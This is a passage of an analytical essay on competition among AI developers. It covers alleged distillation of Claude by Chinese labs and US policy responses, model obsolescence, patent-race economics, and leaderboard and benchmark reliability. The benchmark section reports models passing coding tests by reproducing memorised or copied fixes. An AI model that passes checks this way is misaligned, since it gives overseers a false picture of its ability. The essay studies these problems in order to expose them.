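| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, tool use | 130 billion |

Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek had Claude write out reasoning that could have led to a finished answer, and grade answers against a set of criteria for use in reinforcement learning. It also says that laboratories sometimes want Claude to generate tens of thousands of distinct tasks. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. If so, a follower can start collecting data from a new model almost at once, and most of its remaining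 lag is the time it takes to turn that data into its own model.

These claims come from Anthropic, a competitor of the accused companies. Anthropic describes the technical records behind the claims but has not published those records, so outsiders cannot check the counts or the attribution. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* reports that OpenAI and Google made similar complaints that month. Both also compete with the accused companies.

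Lichtenberg's *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (2026), published in Fortune the next day, contains no reply from the three laboratories. In July, Moonshot denied that distillation explained its Kimi K3 model, telling a Chinese newspaper that the gains came from changes to the model's architecture. That denial concerns a later model and leaves open whether Moonshot collected Claude's outputs. The Chinese government has rejected the American accusations as baseless, DW reports.

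Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher cited by Epoch AI, assumes 10,000 tokens per exchange, which gives a total of about 165 billion tokens for the three companies' alleged exchanges. That is just over 1 per cent of the 14.8 trillion tokens on which DeepSeek pretrained V3, the model underlying R1. This token estimate could easily be several times too high or too low. It probably overstates the amount of distinct text, because long coding sessions tend to send the same material repeatedly.

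But the size of a pretraining corpus is a poor guide to how much distillation data a developer needs. DeepSeek used only about 4 billion tokens to distil R1 into smaller models. On the same assumption, MiniMax got more than 30 times that amount from Claude, enough to matter for post-training. DeepSeek got less than half as much from Claude as it used to distil R1, so the February figures support a much weaker claim about DeepSeek than about MiniMax.

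Later allegations involve far more data. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, attributes over 151 million exchanges to Alibaba and over 23 million to Moonshot between May and July. At 10,000 tokens each, Alibaba's would come to about 1.5 trillion tokens, or a tenth of V3's pretraining corpus. In June, according to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic had given senators a figure of 28.8 million for Alibaba, covering April to June. Either the activity grew sharply in the summer or Anthropic later found much more of it, so the figure from any one month may be incomplete.

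### How much does distillation explain?

The American government attributes China's progress mostly to distillation. In September 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese developers of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Their advisory called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy, according to CyberScoop. An American official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason the gap had narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design, according to The Straits Times.

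Experiments with known teachers and students suggest how large the effect could be. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, the student with 32 billion parameters scored 94.3 per cent on MATH, a set of competition problems, against R1's 97.3. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, it scored 62.1 per cent against 71.5. The smallest student, with 1.5 billion parameters, fell much further behind, scoring 28.9 per cent on the harder AIME mathematics competition against R1's 79.8.

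Epoch AI calculates that distillation cut the pretraining compute needed for a given score several-fold on GPQA and by orders of magnitude on MATH. It distrusts the larger saving because a student model can do very well on a narrow set of tests without acquiring the teacher's wider abilities. Evidence across many benchmarks suggests a smaller effect. Olmo 3, an open model whose training included some distillation, beat the best open models of its size with one-sixth as many training tokens, and other parts of its training must have contributed to that result. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can cut compute needs several-fold, but probably not tenfold.

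Lambert similarly thinks that 100 billion tokens from Claude could "meaningfully improve" a model's post-training, but that good reasoning across many kinds of task still requires large-scale reinforcement learning. Anthropic reports that, in its own research, distillation brought significant gains with fewer exchanges than the Chinese companies allegedly collected. This is evidence that distillation matters, but it does not show how well any particular company used its data.

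Followers could make up the difference in compute by combining distillation with better methods. Suppose distillation reduces the compute needed by a factor of 4, which is within Epoch AI's "several-fold", and better methods reduce it by a factor of 6 a year. Over a six-month lag, better methods would save a factor of about 2.4, bringing the combined saving to nearly a factor of 10. The calculation is only an illustration, since the factor of 6 may already include some distillation, but it shows how a follower with a tenth of the compute could stay about half a year behind without concealing a huge training run or copying everything.

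The case of Kimi K3 is harder to judge. According to Caixin Global (2026), the agencies allege that Moonshot trained K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. Moonshot released K3 the month after Fable 5, so the data could hardly have shaped K3's pretraining, though it could have improved its post-training. Moonshot credits a better architecture, which could also be true.

Just Security, which favours sanctions, concedes that the public record does not show how much any particular laboratory relies on distillation. The American agencies are therefore more confident than the published evidence justifies. The evidence supports the claim that distillation has contributed substantially, especially to coding and reasoning, but not the claim that Chinese developers would have little without it.

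Distillation is also limited as a way to win, because a follower cannot collect data from a model until it has access, and leaders can reserve their best models for selected customers. Anthropic says it saw no distillation attempts against its Mythos models, which are not available to the general public.

### NSTM-4 and the attempt to stop distillation

On 23 April 2026 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, issued National Security and Technology Memorandum 4 (NSTM-4), which accuses foreign entities, mainly in China, of deliberate industrial-scale distillation. According to Just Security, the memorandum commits the government to sharing information about the campaigns with American companies, helping the companies coordinate, developing good defensive practice with them, and exploring ways to hold foreign actors accountable. It imposes no penalties.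 Kratsios also argued that distilled models' abilities might not last as detection improved, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). PC Gamer reported that the Chinese embassy called the accusations "pure slander".

A day earlier, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. The bill would give the executive branch 180 days to identify the foreign entities responsible, require a public list of them and authorise sanctions. The president could decide whether to use the sanctions. Just Security considers this an advantage because a threat that the president can withdraw gives the companies a reason to stop. The bill still had to pass the full House and the Senate.

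The administration applied more pressure over the summer. A presidential memorandum of 5 June told agencies to work with companies to protect advanced models, and in July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions against firms whose covert distillation amounted to theft. American officials raised distillation with Chinese regulators in Chengdu the same month. The Chinese side defended it as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no firm commitment. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the United States had not responded to distillation by adding any Chinese open-weight developer to its Entity List, which restricts exports to named organisations.

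One difficulty is that distillation itself is legal and common. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict how their models' outputs can be used to build competing systems, but developers everywhere distil their own large models into cheaper ones. In July, Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft and others published a letter urging policymakers not to confuse this practice with unauthorised data collection. A Chinese compliance specialist told Caixin Global that neither American nor Chinese law clearly defines distillation, which would help explain why the American companies have lobbied instead of suing.

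So for now the companies are defending themselves. They look for unusual usage, check customers' identities more carefully and make their models' reasoning harder to extract. In October Anthropic added limits on how users can alter earlier parts of a conversation and strengthened the separation between its models. Companies could defend themselves better by sharing more information about suspicious accounts, but Just Security reports that uncertainty about antitrust law has held them back.

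By November these defences appeared to be having some effect. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report, cites an unnamed person who says that safeguards against distillation helped delay Z.ai's next flagship, GLM-5.5. A second person says that they slowed Moonshot, which began to distil models from Google and Meta when Anthropic's and OpenAI's became harder to use. A company may therefore do little to slow followers by protecting its own model if a rival's is almost as good and easier to reach. Followers can easily find such substitutes because the gaps between the American leaders are small.

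The delays are some of the best evidence that distillation matters to Chinese developers, although the reports of them rely on anonymous accounts. New American restrictions on overseas computing, which took effect on 19 November, will make later delays harder to interpret. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), expects safeguards against distillation to slow post-training and the smaller updates between flagships first, and limits on computing to do more to slow the large pretraining runs behind the flagships. Z.ai did release a smaller update, GLM-5.4, in late November. The company built it on an existing model with 750 billion parameters and says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models about three or four times as large.

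## Does each new generation of models reset the race?

A new kind of battleship helped the weaker navy by making the stronger navy's larger fleet less valuable. A new AI model would reset the race in the same way only if it devalued most of what the leading developer had built up. New models make old ones nearly worthless within a year or two, but old models are a small part of what a leading developer owns.

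### How quickly a model loses its value

A top model typically loses first place after about seven weeks, but customers keep using it for much longer. Its commercial life ends, at the latest, when its developer stops offering it. The withdrawal dates in the table come from Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, from Make's *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* for Claude Opus 4, and from Private DevOps, a technical website, for OpenAI's two models. Each service period starts on the date in the model's version name, and some of the withdrawals were only planned when the companies announced them.

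| Model | Version date | Withdrawal | Months in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | Feb 2024 | Jan 2026 | 22 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Jun 2024 | Oct 2025 | 16 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Feb 2025 | Feb 2026 | 12 |
| o3 | Apr 2025 | Dec 2026 | 20 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | Jun 2026 | 13 |
| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | Dec 2026 | 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nov 2025 | Jan 2027 | 15 |

A model can lose most of its traffic before its developer withdraws it. *OpenAI to Retire GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 Models in February 2026* (2026) reports that GPT-4o had only 0.1 per cent of daily traffic when OpenAI announced its removal from ChatGPT, less than two years after its release. That figure partly reflects OpenAI's own choices, since most people use whichever model a company puts in front of them. Some users still preferred GPT-4o, and VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model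 in February 2026* describes a passionate campaign to keep it. Prices also fall. Anthropic listed Claude Opus 4 at $15 per million input tokens in May 2025 and the more capable Claude Opus 4.5 at $5 six months later.

AI models become obsolete faster than warships did, but their obsolescence does less to help rivals catch up. Huntington cites a British naval expert who calculated that the Dreadnought forced Britain to write off 75 warships and Germany only 28. Both countries had bought those ships over decades. A leading AI developer would lose perhaps two years' worth of models, which it would soon have replaced anyway.

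The leaders also replace their old models rather than protect them. OpenAI has repeatedly displaced its own top model, which is closer to the policy Fisher adopted in 1904 than to the British Admiralty's earlier protection of its wooden ships. One reason is that old models are expensive to keep. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* attributes retirements to the cost and complexity of maintaining public access.

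### Reasoning models and simultaneous discovery

Huntington's claim that rivals innovate at nearly the same time holds up much better. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024. DeepSeek previewed its own reasoning model in November, followed by Alibaba about a week later and Google in December. Anthropic added extended reasoning to Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. Five developers had reasoning models within five and a half months, about half the time between the American and Soviet hydrogen bombs.

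It is harder to tell whether the followers discovered the method independently or copied it, which matters because secrecy slows only copying. DeepSeek's preview came about ten weeks after OpenAI's, and training alone would have taken about three months, so DeepSeek had probably begun similar work already. But o1-preview showed that the approach worked and was worth a large investment.

The method also spread faster than the performance, since Chinese developers took seven months to match the full version of o1 on the ECI. The new method gave all developers a new starting point, but some could do more with it than others.

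### From one copy to millions of users

Huntington thought slow production would keep the first power from exploiting its lead. He compared production time with use time, or how long a weapon takes to build in quantity with how long it remains useful. Production is much less of an obstacle in AI, where the ratio of the two is close to zero because a developer can copy a finished model almost at once and then keep it in service for a year or more. If the Confederacy had been able to copy the *Merrimac* overnight, its single day of supremacy might have mattered a great deal.

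A follower in AI therefore has much less warning than Germany had in 1905, but it can start distilling a widely released model the day it comes out.

Chips remain scarce. Each running copy of a model needs them, so the number of customers a developer can serve depends on the machines it has already bought or rented. The slow part of production is now building the data centre rather than the weapon, and the same data centre can run the next model. Instant copying therefore most helps the developer that already has the most chips.

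### What survives a new generation

Chips and data centres play the role in AI that shipyards played in the naval races Huntington described. France's ironclads left British industry intact, and Britain soon restored the 3:2 ratio between the two navies that had existed before 1841. Similarly, a company with ten times its rival's compute still has about ten times as much the day after a model becomes obsolete. Chips also lose value as better ones appear, but over several years.

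Specialised training data also lasts. A developer that has collected thousands of programming tasks, with a reliable way to grade the answers, can use them to train one model after another. But a follower can recover some of the benefit by distilling a model trained on the data. Experienced staff carry over as well, unless a rival hires them.

In their retirement notices, developers try to move customers to their newer models. Anthropic recommends Claude Opus 5.5 to users of Opus 4.5, and according to VentureBeat, OpenAI encouraged developers who used GPT-4o to adopt GPT-5.1. Make, which sells software for automating office tasks, offered its users Claude Sonnet 4.6 in place of Claude Sonnet 4. Each retirement also gives rivals a chance to win customers, who have to change their software anyway, but following the recommendation is usually less work. Revenue from the customers who stay helps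 pay for the chips, data and staff needed for the next generation of models.

### Why spending keeps rising

Huntington's claim that a qualitative race does not normally raise total spending fails for AI. One of his examples is the American military budget, which at first fell considerably when the armed forces adopted nuclear weapons between 1953 and 1956. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, up 77 per cent from $410 billion in 2025, according to Financial Times figures reported by Tom's Hardware. Amazon later raised its plan to about $220 billion.

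Not all of this money goes into AI, and the companies expect to earn it back from customers, whereas navies could not expect to earn back what they spent on battleships. A growing market can support growing investment for a long time. Huntington's exception for states that keep both old and new weapons does not explain the increase, because AI developers switch their old models off.

The better explanation is that the qualitative race in models depends on a quantitative race in computing. Each generation competes on new capabilities, which developers obtain partly by using more chips. Huntington also thought that qualitative races favoured small firms specialising in innovation, while quantitative races favoured large industrial corporations. Some leading AI developers began as small research companies but now depend on some of the world's largest corporations for computing.

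### When does a small lead end the contest?

Economists have studied a similar problem, in which firms race to make a discovery and each must decide whether to keep spending. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983), Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues show that a tiny head start can be enough to end such a race at once.

In their simplest model, two firms compete for a patent worth V. Research costs each firm c per unit of time. A firm that has spent time ω on research has a chance μ(ω) of making the discovery in the next unit of time, and this chance rises with experience. Its expected profit per unit of time is therefore

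μ(ω)V − c

which is negative at first and becomes positive later. One firm could make money from the whole project, but two firms racing to the end would both expect a loss. Neither can speed up its research.

If one firm starts slightly earlier, the other drops out immediately. The early firm will always be the first to reach the level of experience at which continuing is profitable whatever its rival does. At that point the later firm would still expect a loss and would have to drop out. Knowing this, it has no reason to spend anything in the meantime. The result holds even though discovery depends partly on luck and the later firm might have won.

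The follower competes if it has some chance of overtaking the leader. Fudenberg and colleagues describe two ways this can happen. Research may have several stages, and a lucky follower can finish the first before the leader does. Or firms may learn about each other's progress only after a delay, so a follower can catch up before the leader can respond.

In the version with a delay, firms move towards the discovery in steps. In each period a firm can stop, take one step, or sprint, which means taking two steps at more than double the cost. Suppose the patent is worth 10, one step costs 1 and two steps cost 3. The leader is one step from the end and the follower is two. If the leader always took one step, the follower could sprint, tie and win half the time. But if the leader always sprinted, the follower would give up and the leader would have wasted money on sprinting. In equilibrium each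 firm sprints 40 per cent of the time, and the follower wins 12 per cent of the time. A follower two or more steps behind always drops out, however valuable the patent is.

AI resembles the patent-race models in which a follower can overtake the leader, because new methods such as reasoning divide the work into stages and developers often learn how good a rival's model is only when it comes out. But a patent race has one finish line and gives most of the reward to the winner. AI companies release new models indefinitely and the second-best developer still has customers, so followers have more reason to continue than they do in any of the patent-race models.

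Leaks also have a different effect in AI. In the model, seeing a rival's progress sooner helps the leader, because the leader can respond before the follower catches up. Leaks in AI often reveal a rival's methods as well as its progress, and knowing those methods helps followers.

### Why close rivals spend the most

Grossman and Shapiro (1987), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, model two firms that need to complete two stages of research, with some luck involved in each, and can vary how hard they work. The leader spends more than the follower, and both spend more if the follower draws level. Kassab and Xie (2025), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, paired people anonymously in simulated patent races and similarly found that average effort was highest when the two players were tied.

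Koubi applies this kind of model to military competition, with states racing for a new weapon instead of firms racing for a patent. The theory helps explain why spending can rise when leads are short. In these models, near-equality makes both sides spend more because either could be ahead after the next success, whereas Huntington thought it would be reassuring. The American AI companies fit this pattern, since they are close together and rapidly increasing their investment. States fit it less well because a government that falls behind cannot drop out as easily as a firm can abandon a product.

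### When do leads grow?

Budd, Harris and Vickers (1993), in *A Model of the Evolution of Duopoly*, ask which of two firms will work harder when one is ahead. The firms' efforts and chance determine how the gap between them changes. The gap tends to move in whichever direction increases the firms' combined profit, after the cost of their efforts.

Suppose two firms earn 3 each when they are level. When one is a step ahead, the leader earns 6 and the laggard 1, and when it is two steps ahead, they earn 10 and 0. From a one-step lead, the leader would earn 7 more by moving two steps ahead than by being caught, while the laggard would earn only 3 more by catching up than by falling two steps behind. The leader therefore has more reason to work, and its lead tends to grow. If customers deliberately supported a second supplier, the profits might instead be 5 each when the firms are level, 6 and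 3 at one step apart, and 7 and 1 at two. The laggard would then have more reason to work, because it would have 4 at stake and the leader only 2.

Competition between similar AI models pushes prices down, which makes the first pattern more likely. But current profits are a poor guide to effort in an industry where investors finance years of spending in advance. Budd and colleagues also find cases where the laggard works harder even though all the other effects favour the leader, so the theory does not guarantee that leads will grow.

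A lead can grow even if both firms spend the same amount. *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect* (Cabral, 2000) models two firms that each have a fixed budget and choose between two lines of research, one slightly more promising. If both choose the same line, they succeed or fail together and the gap stays the same. That suits the leader, but the laggard needs to do something different to catch up, so it chooses the less promising line more often and tends to fall further behind. If one line is much better, both firms choose it. That is roughly what happened with reasoning models, and it kept the followers in the race. Cabral cautions that the result may not hold with more than two competitors, as there are in AI.

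In the benchmark case of *Competition Innovation and the Effect of Knowledge Accumulation* (2023), the leader's research effort rises as its lead grows, while the laggard's falls. That case excludes immediate imitation, so it may not apply to AI, where followers can imitate within months. However, Wagener (2017) finds that large knowledge spillovers between firms can make it harder for a laggard to catch up.

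None of these models settles what will happen in AI, but together they suggest that it matters whether a follower can still overtake the leader after a new method appears. The leading American companies can overtake one another because they can all pay for enormous numbers of chips, so a new method often changes which company is first. Chinese developers learn the same methods but begin each generation with far less computing power, and they have repeatedly ended up about half a year behind. New generations reset the ranking of AI models and wipe out much of the value of existing technical secrets, but computing power, customers and revenue accumulate and give the companies that hold them a better chance of leading the next generation.

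## What do leaderboards and frequent releases do to competitors?

Public leaderboards show customers and investors how a new model compares with its rivals soon after it comes out. A ranking can make even a narrow loss obvious to everyone, but it can also show the losing company that it is barely behind. How rivals should react depends partly on how much the scores mean.

### Votes, tests and combined scores

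Arena, which ranks models by people's votes, previously went by the names Chatbot Arena and LMArena. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, describe the procedure. A visitor types any question, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer before seeing which models wrote them. The site then calculates the set of ratings that best fits all the votes. If models A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the chance that a voter prefers A is

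1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

*GenAI Arena* (2024), which describes a similar platform, gives the example of two models rated 1200 and 1100. Voters should prefer the first about 64 per cent of the time. If a third model is rated 1000, they should prefer the first to the third about 76 per cent of the time, even if nobody has compared the two. The formula therefore ranks every model on one list, provided that people's preferences are reasonably consistent. Only differences between ratings matter, and LMArena's *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* calls the choice of a chess-like scale purely cosmetic.

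Fixed benchmarks are cheap to run and repeatable, but Chiang and colleagues point out that the questions can leak into training data and that some complex tasks have no single right answer. Voting avoids both problems because visitors keep bringing new questions and choose the answer they prefer. Chiang and colleagues found that the votes agreed well with experts' judgements, although the preferred answer may not be the most accurate.

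Like the ECI, the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, is a composite index. Neither index includes price in its rankings. *Anthropic发新模型，OpenAI同日预告新品将安全优先* (2026), a Chinese business report from 第一财经, says that Claude Fable 5.1, set below its maximum effort, scored 65 on the Intelligence Index at $2.72 per task. Claude Opus 5 scored 63 at $2.34, so a customer could reasonably choose the lower-ranked model.

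### Launches on the same day

OpenAI set a new record on the ECI about every ten weeks between September 2024 and February 2026. Companies also release many models that don't set records. Anthropic had four launches between 1 September and 7 October 2026, and several of its launches that year came very close in time to OpenAI's.

| Date in 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI | Time between launches |
|---|---|---|---|
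| 5 February | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.3 Codex | Minutes |
| 16 and 23 April | A new Claude model | GPT-5.5 | One week |
| 1 and 3 September | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra | Two days |
| 22 September | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Sol and Luna | Hours |
| 7 October | Claude Haiku 5.5 | GPT-6 interface for ChatGPT | Same day |

Ropek's *OpenAI launches new agentic coding model* (2026) reports the February launches, Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026) the April ones, and IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* the October ones. In September, Meta also released Muse Spark 1.3 and Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash on the day between the launches of Fable 5.1 and Astra, according to IT之家's *科技巨头密集更新AI模型，“模型疲劳”问题凸显* (2026), which relays a CNBC report.

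Companies that release models this often will sometimes launch on the same day by chance. If Anthropic and OpenAI each had ten notable launches a year, on weekdays picked at random, they would share a launch day about 0.4 times a year, and would share two or more in roughly 6 per cent of years. In the first nine months of 2026, they shared at least two. But launch dates are not random, since companies avoid the same holidays and quiet periods. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told CNBC that everyone was speeding up, and attributed the September cluster partly to people returning from their summer breaks. Such seasonal patterns can explain several launches in one week, but do not explain well why two would happen within minutes of each other.

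The February launches are nevertheless weak evidence of a deliberate response. Nobody can prepare a launch in minutes, so both companies must have been ready beforehand, and to respond deliberately, one would have needed to know or guess the other's plans. The evidence from September is better. On the day Fable 5.1 came out, OpenAI announced that Astra would follow soon, and Altman said Astra had finished training some time earlier. A company with a finished model has some choice over when to release it. But OpenAI was also doing safety work over the summer, which may have determined the date.

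Anthropic shows the clearest sign of deliberate timing. On 19 September, *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (The Straits Times, 2026) cited three unnamed people who said that Anthropic was considering a new model to counter OpenAI's momentum after Astra. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 three days later. *Anthropic, OpenAI release cheaper AI even as safety fears grow* (The Straits Times) reports that OpenAI followed within hours with Sol and Luna, which it claimed were substantially better than Anthropic's top models. Opus 5.5 was probably the model the three people meant, although neither report establishes this.

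### The Leaderboard Illusion

First place on Arena has changed hands even faster. An experimental version of Google's Gemini took it on 14 November 2024, a new version of OpenAI's GPT-4o took it on 20 November, and another Gemini took it back the next day. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) argues that no company could develop two top-ranked models in a week, so Google had probably been testing several at once.

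"The Leaderboard Illusion" examined two million votes on 243 models from 42 developers, covering January 2024 to April 2025. Chatbot Arena let developers test unreleased models anonymously without requiring them to publish the results. Between January and March 2025, the researchers identified 27 private variants from Meta, shortly before it released Llama 4, ten from Google and none from academic laboratories.

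A company that tests many variants and publishes only the best score will tend to publish one that is too high, because every rating contains some luck and the highest of several usually contains more good luck than most. When researchers entered the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, under two names, it received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked in between. Two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, received 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

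The study's estimate of the effect's size is less convincing. Its summary gives a rise of about 100 points in the best score from testing ten variants, while its main text gives about 50 points from testing 20. Both figures come from a simulation. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objects that the researchers chose the spread of scores in that simulation arbitrarily. It puts the boost at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says the boost disappears as new votes arrive.

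LMArena's estimate is probably closer to the truth, at least for variants of equal quality. The two Aya-Vision-8B ratings had margins of error of about 20 points. If those are 95 per cent intervals, the best of 27 identical variants would score about 20 points too high on average, and more votes would reduce the excess. But even 11 points is more than a quarter of the 39-point gap between the best American and Chinese models on Arena in March 2026.

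LMArena also says, correctly, that the two ratings of the identical model differed by no more than statistical noise. But this does not address the researchers' criticism that a company can choose the result with the most favourable noise. New votes after release correct for that selection, but only after the company has announced its first place.

Another dispute concerns variants that really differ. LMArena thinks it is good that Arena helps developers find their best model. But a company can also use the votes to find the version that voters like most, which may not be what customers want. The programmer Simon Willison says the version of Llama 4 that did so well on Arena was not the one Meta released.

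The researchers disclosed that several of them worked for Cohere, a developer that competes on Arena, so they had an interest in the outcome too. LMArena replied that any developer could test as many variants as its capacity allowed, and that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025. LMArena's September 2025 policy still allows multiple variants, but it addresses complaints in the study by labeling scores as preliminary until enough new votes come in after release and by providing a public list of retired models.

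### The same model at 62.7 and 99.9 per cent

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that a player has to work out without instructions. The score depends on how few actions a model needs compared with people. A model can play only through a harness, which is software that shows it each screen, carries out its moves and determines how much it remembers.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's memory features, which preserve Astra's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long histories. The table shows Astra's score and the test's cost at three levels of reasoning effort.

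| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |

Astra did better at the lowest effort with the Provider Adapter than at the highest effort with the Standard harness. OpenAI had already complained about the official set-up in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). With that set-up, an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, lost its private reasoning after every move and had to work out the game again. Changing two settings raised its score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent.

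OpenAI reasonably argues that a test should use the same settings as its customers. ARC Prize also has good reason to keep the Standard harness, which tests every developer's model under the same conditions. It now publishes both scores, but comparing scores from different harnesses is misleading. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how the 99.9 per cent figure from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* launch page spread alongside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, which came from the Standard harness. The Next Web had made the same mistake in its own coverage. The improvement on the Standard harness was still very large, from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent.

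The choice of harness may even determine which model appears to be ahead. Claude Opus 5's official score is 30.16 per cent, about half of Astra's on the Standard harness. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims that Opus 5 reached 99.95 per cent with the company's own harness. The figure comes from a vendor promoting its product and needs independent confirmation, but it suggests that Astra's seemingly perfect score is poor evidence of a lead.

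### Two audits of coding tests

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. A model receives a problem description and the project's code, writes a fix, and succeeds if the fix passes hidden tests. In the six months to early 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) examined 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent, or about 82 problems. Some tests, for instance, required a function name that the problem description never mentioned. The flawed problems make up about 16 per cent of the benchmark, so a model that solved all the rest would score about 84 per cent. The best models already scored close to that, and much of the remaining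 competition was over problems that a good programmer could fail.

Models could pass some of those problems anyway because they had seen the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the original fix or exact details from the description for some problems. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

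That recommendation did not last long. The best score on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then reported that 27.4 per cent of the tasks were broken according to its automated review, and 34.1 per cent according to human engineers. A model that passed every sound task and no broken ones would score between 66 and 73 per cent. The leading models must have passed some broken tasks, either because weak tests accepted incomplete fixes or because the models guessed or had memorised what the tests required. Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied fixes from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

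OpenAI competes on these tests, so it has a stake in which ones are abandoned. But its own model was among those that had been exposed to the answers, and a separate audit in the forum post *SWE-bench Pro is even worse* found that 15 to 24 per cent of the cases were unsolvable.

### Do visible scores intensify rivalry?

Rankings exaggerate small differences. The two identical Aya models scored 17 points apart, which means voters would prefer the higher-scoring one about 52 per cent of the time, yet the other ranked five places lower. A company whose model ranks below a rival's in this way may feel it has to respond, even though its model is no worse.

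By contrast, Huntington thought that rivals who could see they were roughly equal would have less to fear. For that to hold in AI, companies would have to trust the scores and expect their rivals to hold back too. Public scores also give little reassurance about a rival's model that is finished but unreleased, as Astra was for part of the summer. In Grossman and Shapiro's model, firms work hardest when they are level, so learning that a race is close could make both sides speed up.

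The events of September 2026 fit the less reassuring view better. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down, and Altman agreed, but within days their companies released competing models on or around the same afternoon. Amodei had asked developers to slow improvements in capabilities, and the new models were mainly cheaper alternatives to existing flagships, so the releases did not quite break a promise. Both companies also had commercial reasons to release them, including pressure to earn a return on huge investments and competition from low-cost Chinese models. Leaderboards may have added to a rivalry that would have existed without them.

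Leaderboards' influence is easiest to see in what developers pay for and release. *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round* (Roof and Drew) lists OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft among LMArena's paying customers, which gives LMArena a financial relationship with companies it ranks. The Next Web (2026) reports that its evaluation service reached $30 million in annualised revenue within about three months and had more than tripled that by June 2026. LMArena says that votes have changed how companies train models and which ones they release. It has an interest in saying so, but its critics agree that a clear lead on Arena can decide which candidate a company releases.

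Evidence about customers is mostly anecdotal. *Anthropic and OpenAI Release New Models on February 5th*, published in the newsletter Price Per Token the day after the launches, noted that GPT-5.3 Codex had scored 77.3 on a coding benchmark, against 65.4 for Opus 4.6. The writer had used Anthropic's coding tool for six months and was now interested in trying OpenAI's. Other buyers are tired of comparing models. The head of the cloud company Runpod told CNBC that "model fatigue" had become a real problem.

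Investors seem less sensitive to which company leads in a given week. In early September private investors valued both OpenAI and Anthropic at close to $1 trillion, although the lead between them kept changing. The effect of public rankings on government policy is even harder to trace. Officials in Washington talk about the narrowing gap with China, but the American and British governments also run their own tests.

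## When would AI-driven research make a lead grow?

Leads in AI have been short while people have done most of the research. If AI models take over that work, the developer with the best model will also have the best researchers, and its lead could compound, because being ahead would speed up its own research. For that to happen, better models would have to speed up research by more than its growing difficulty slows it down, and the leader would have to gain more from the speed-up than followers gain from copying.

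### The research equation

Economists often describe research with an equation that Charles Jones proposed in 1995 to explain economic growth. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, apply it to AI software, meaning the algorithms, data and training methods that developers use on a given stock of chips:

dA/dt = E^λ × A^(1−β)

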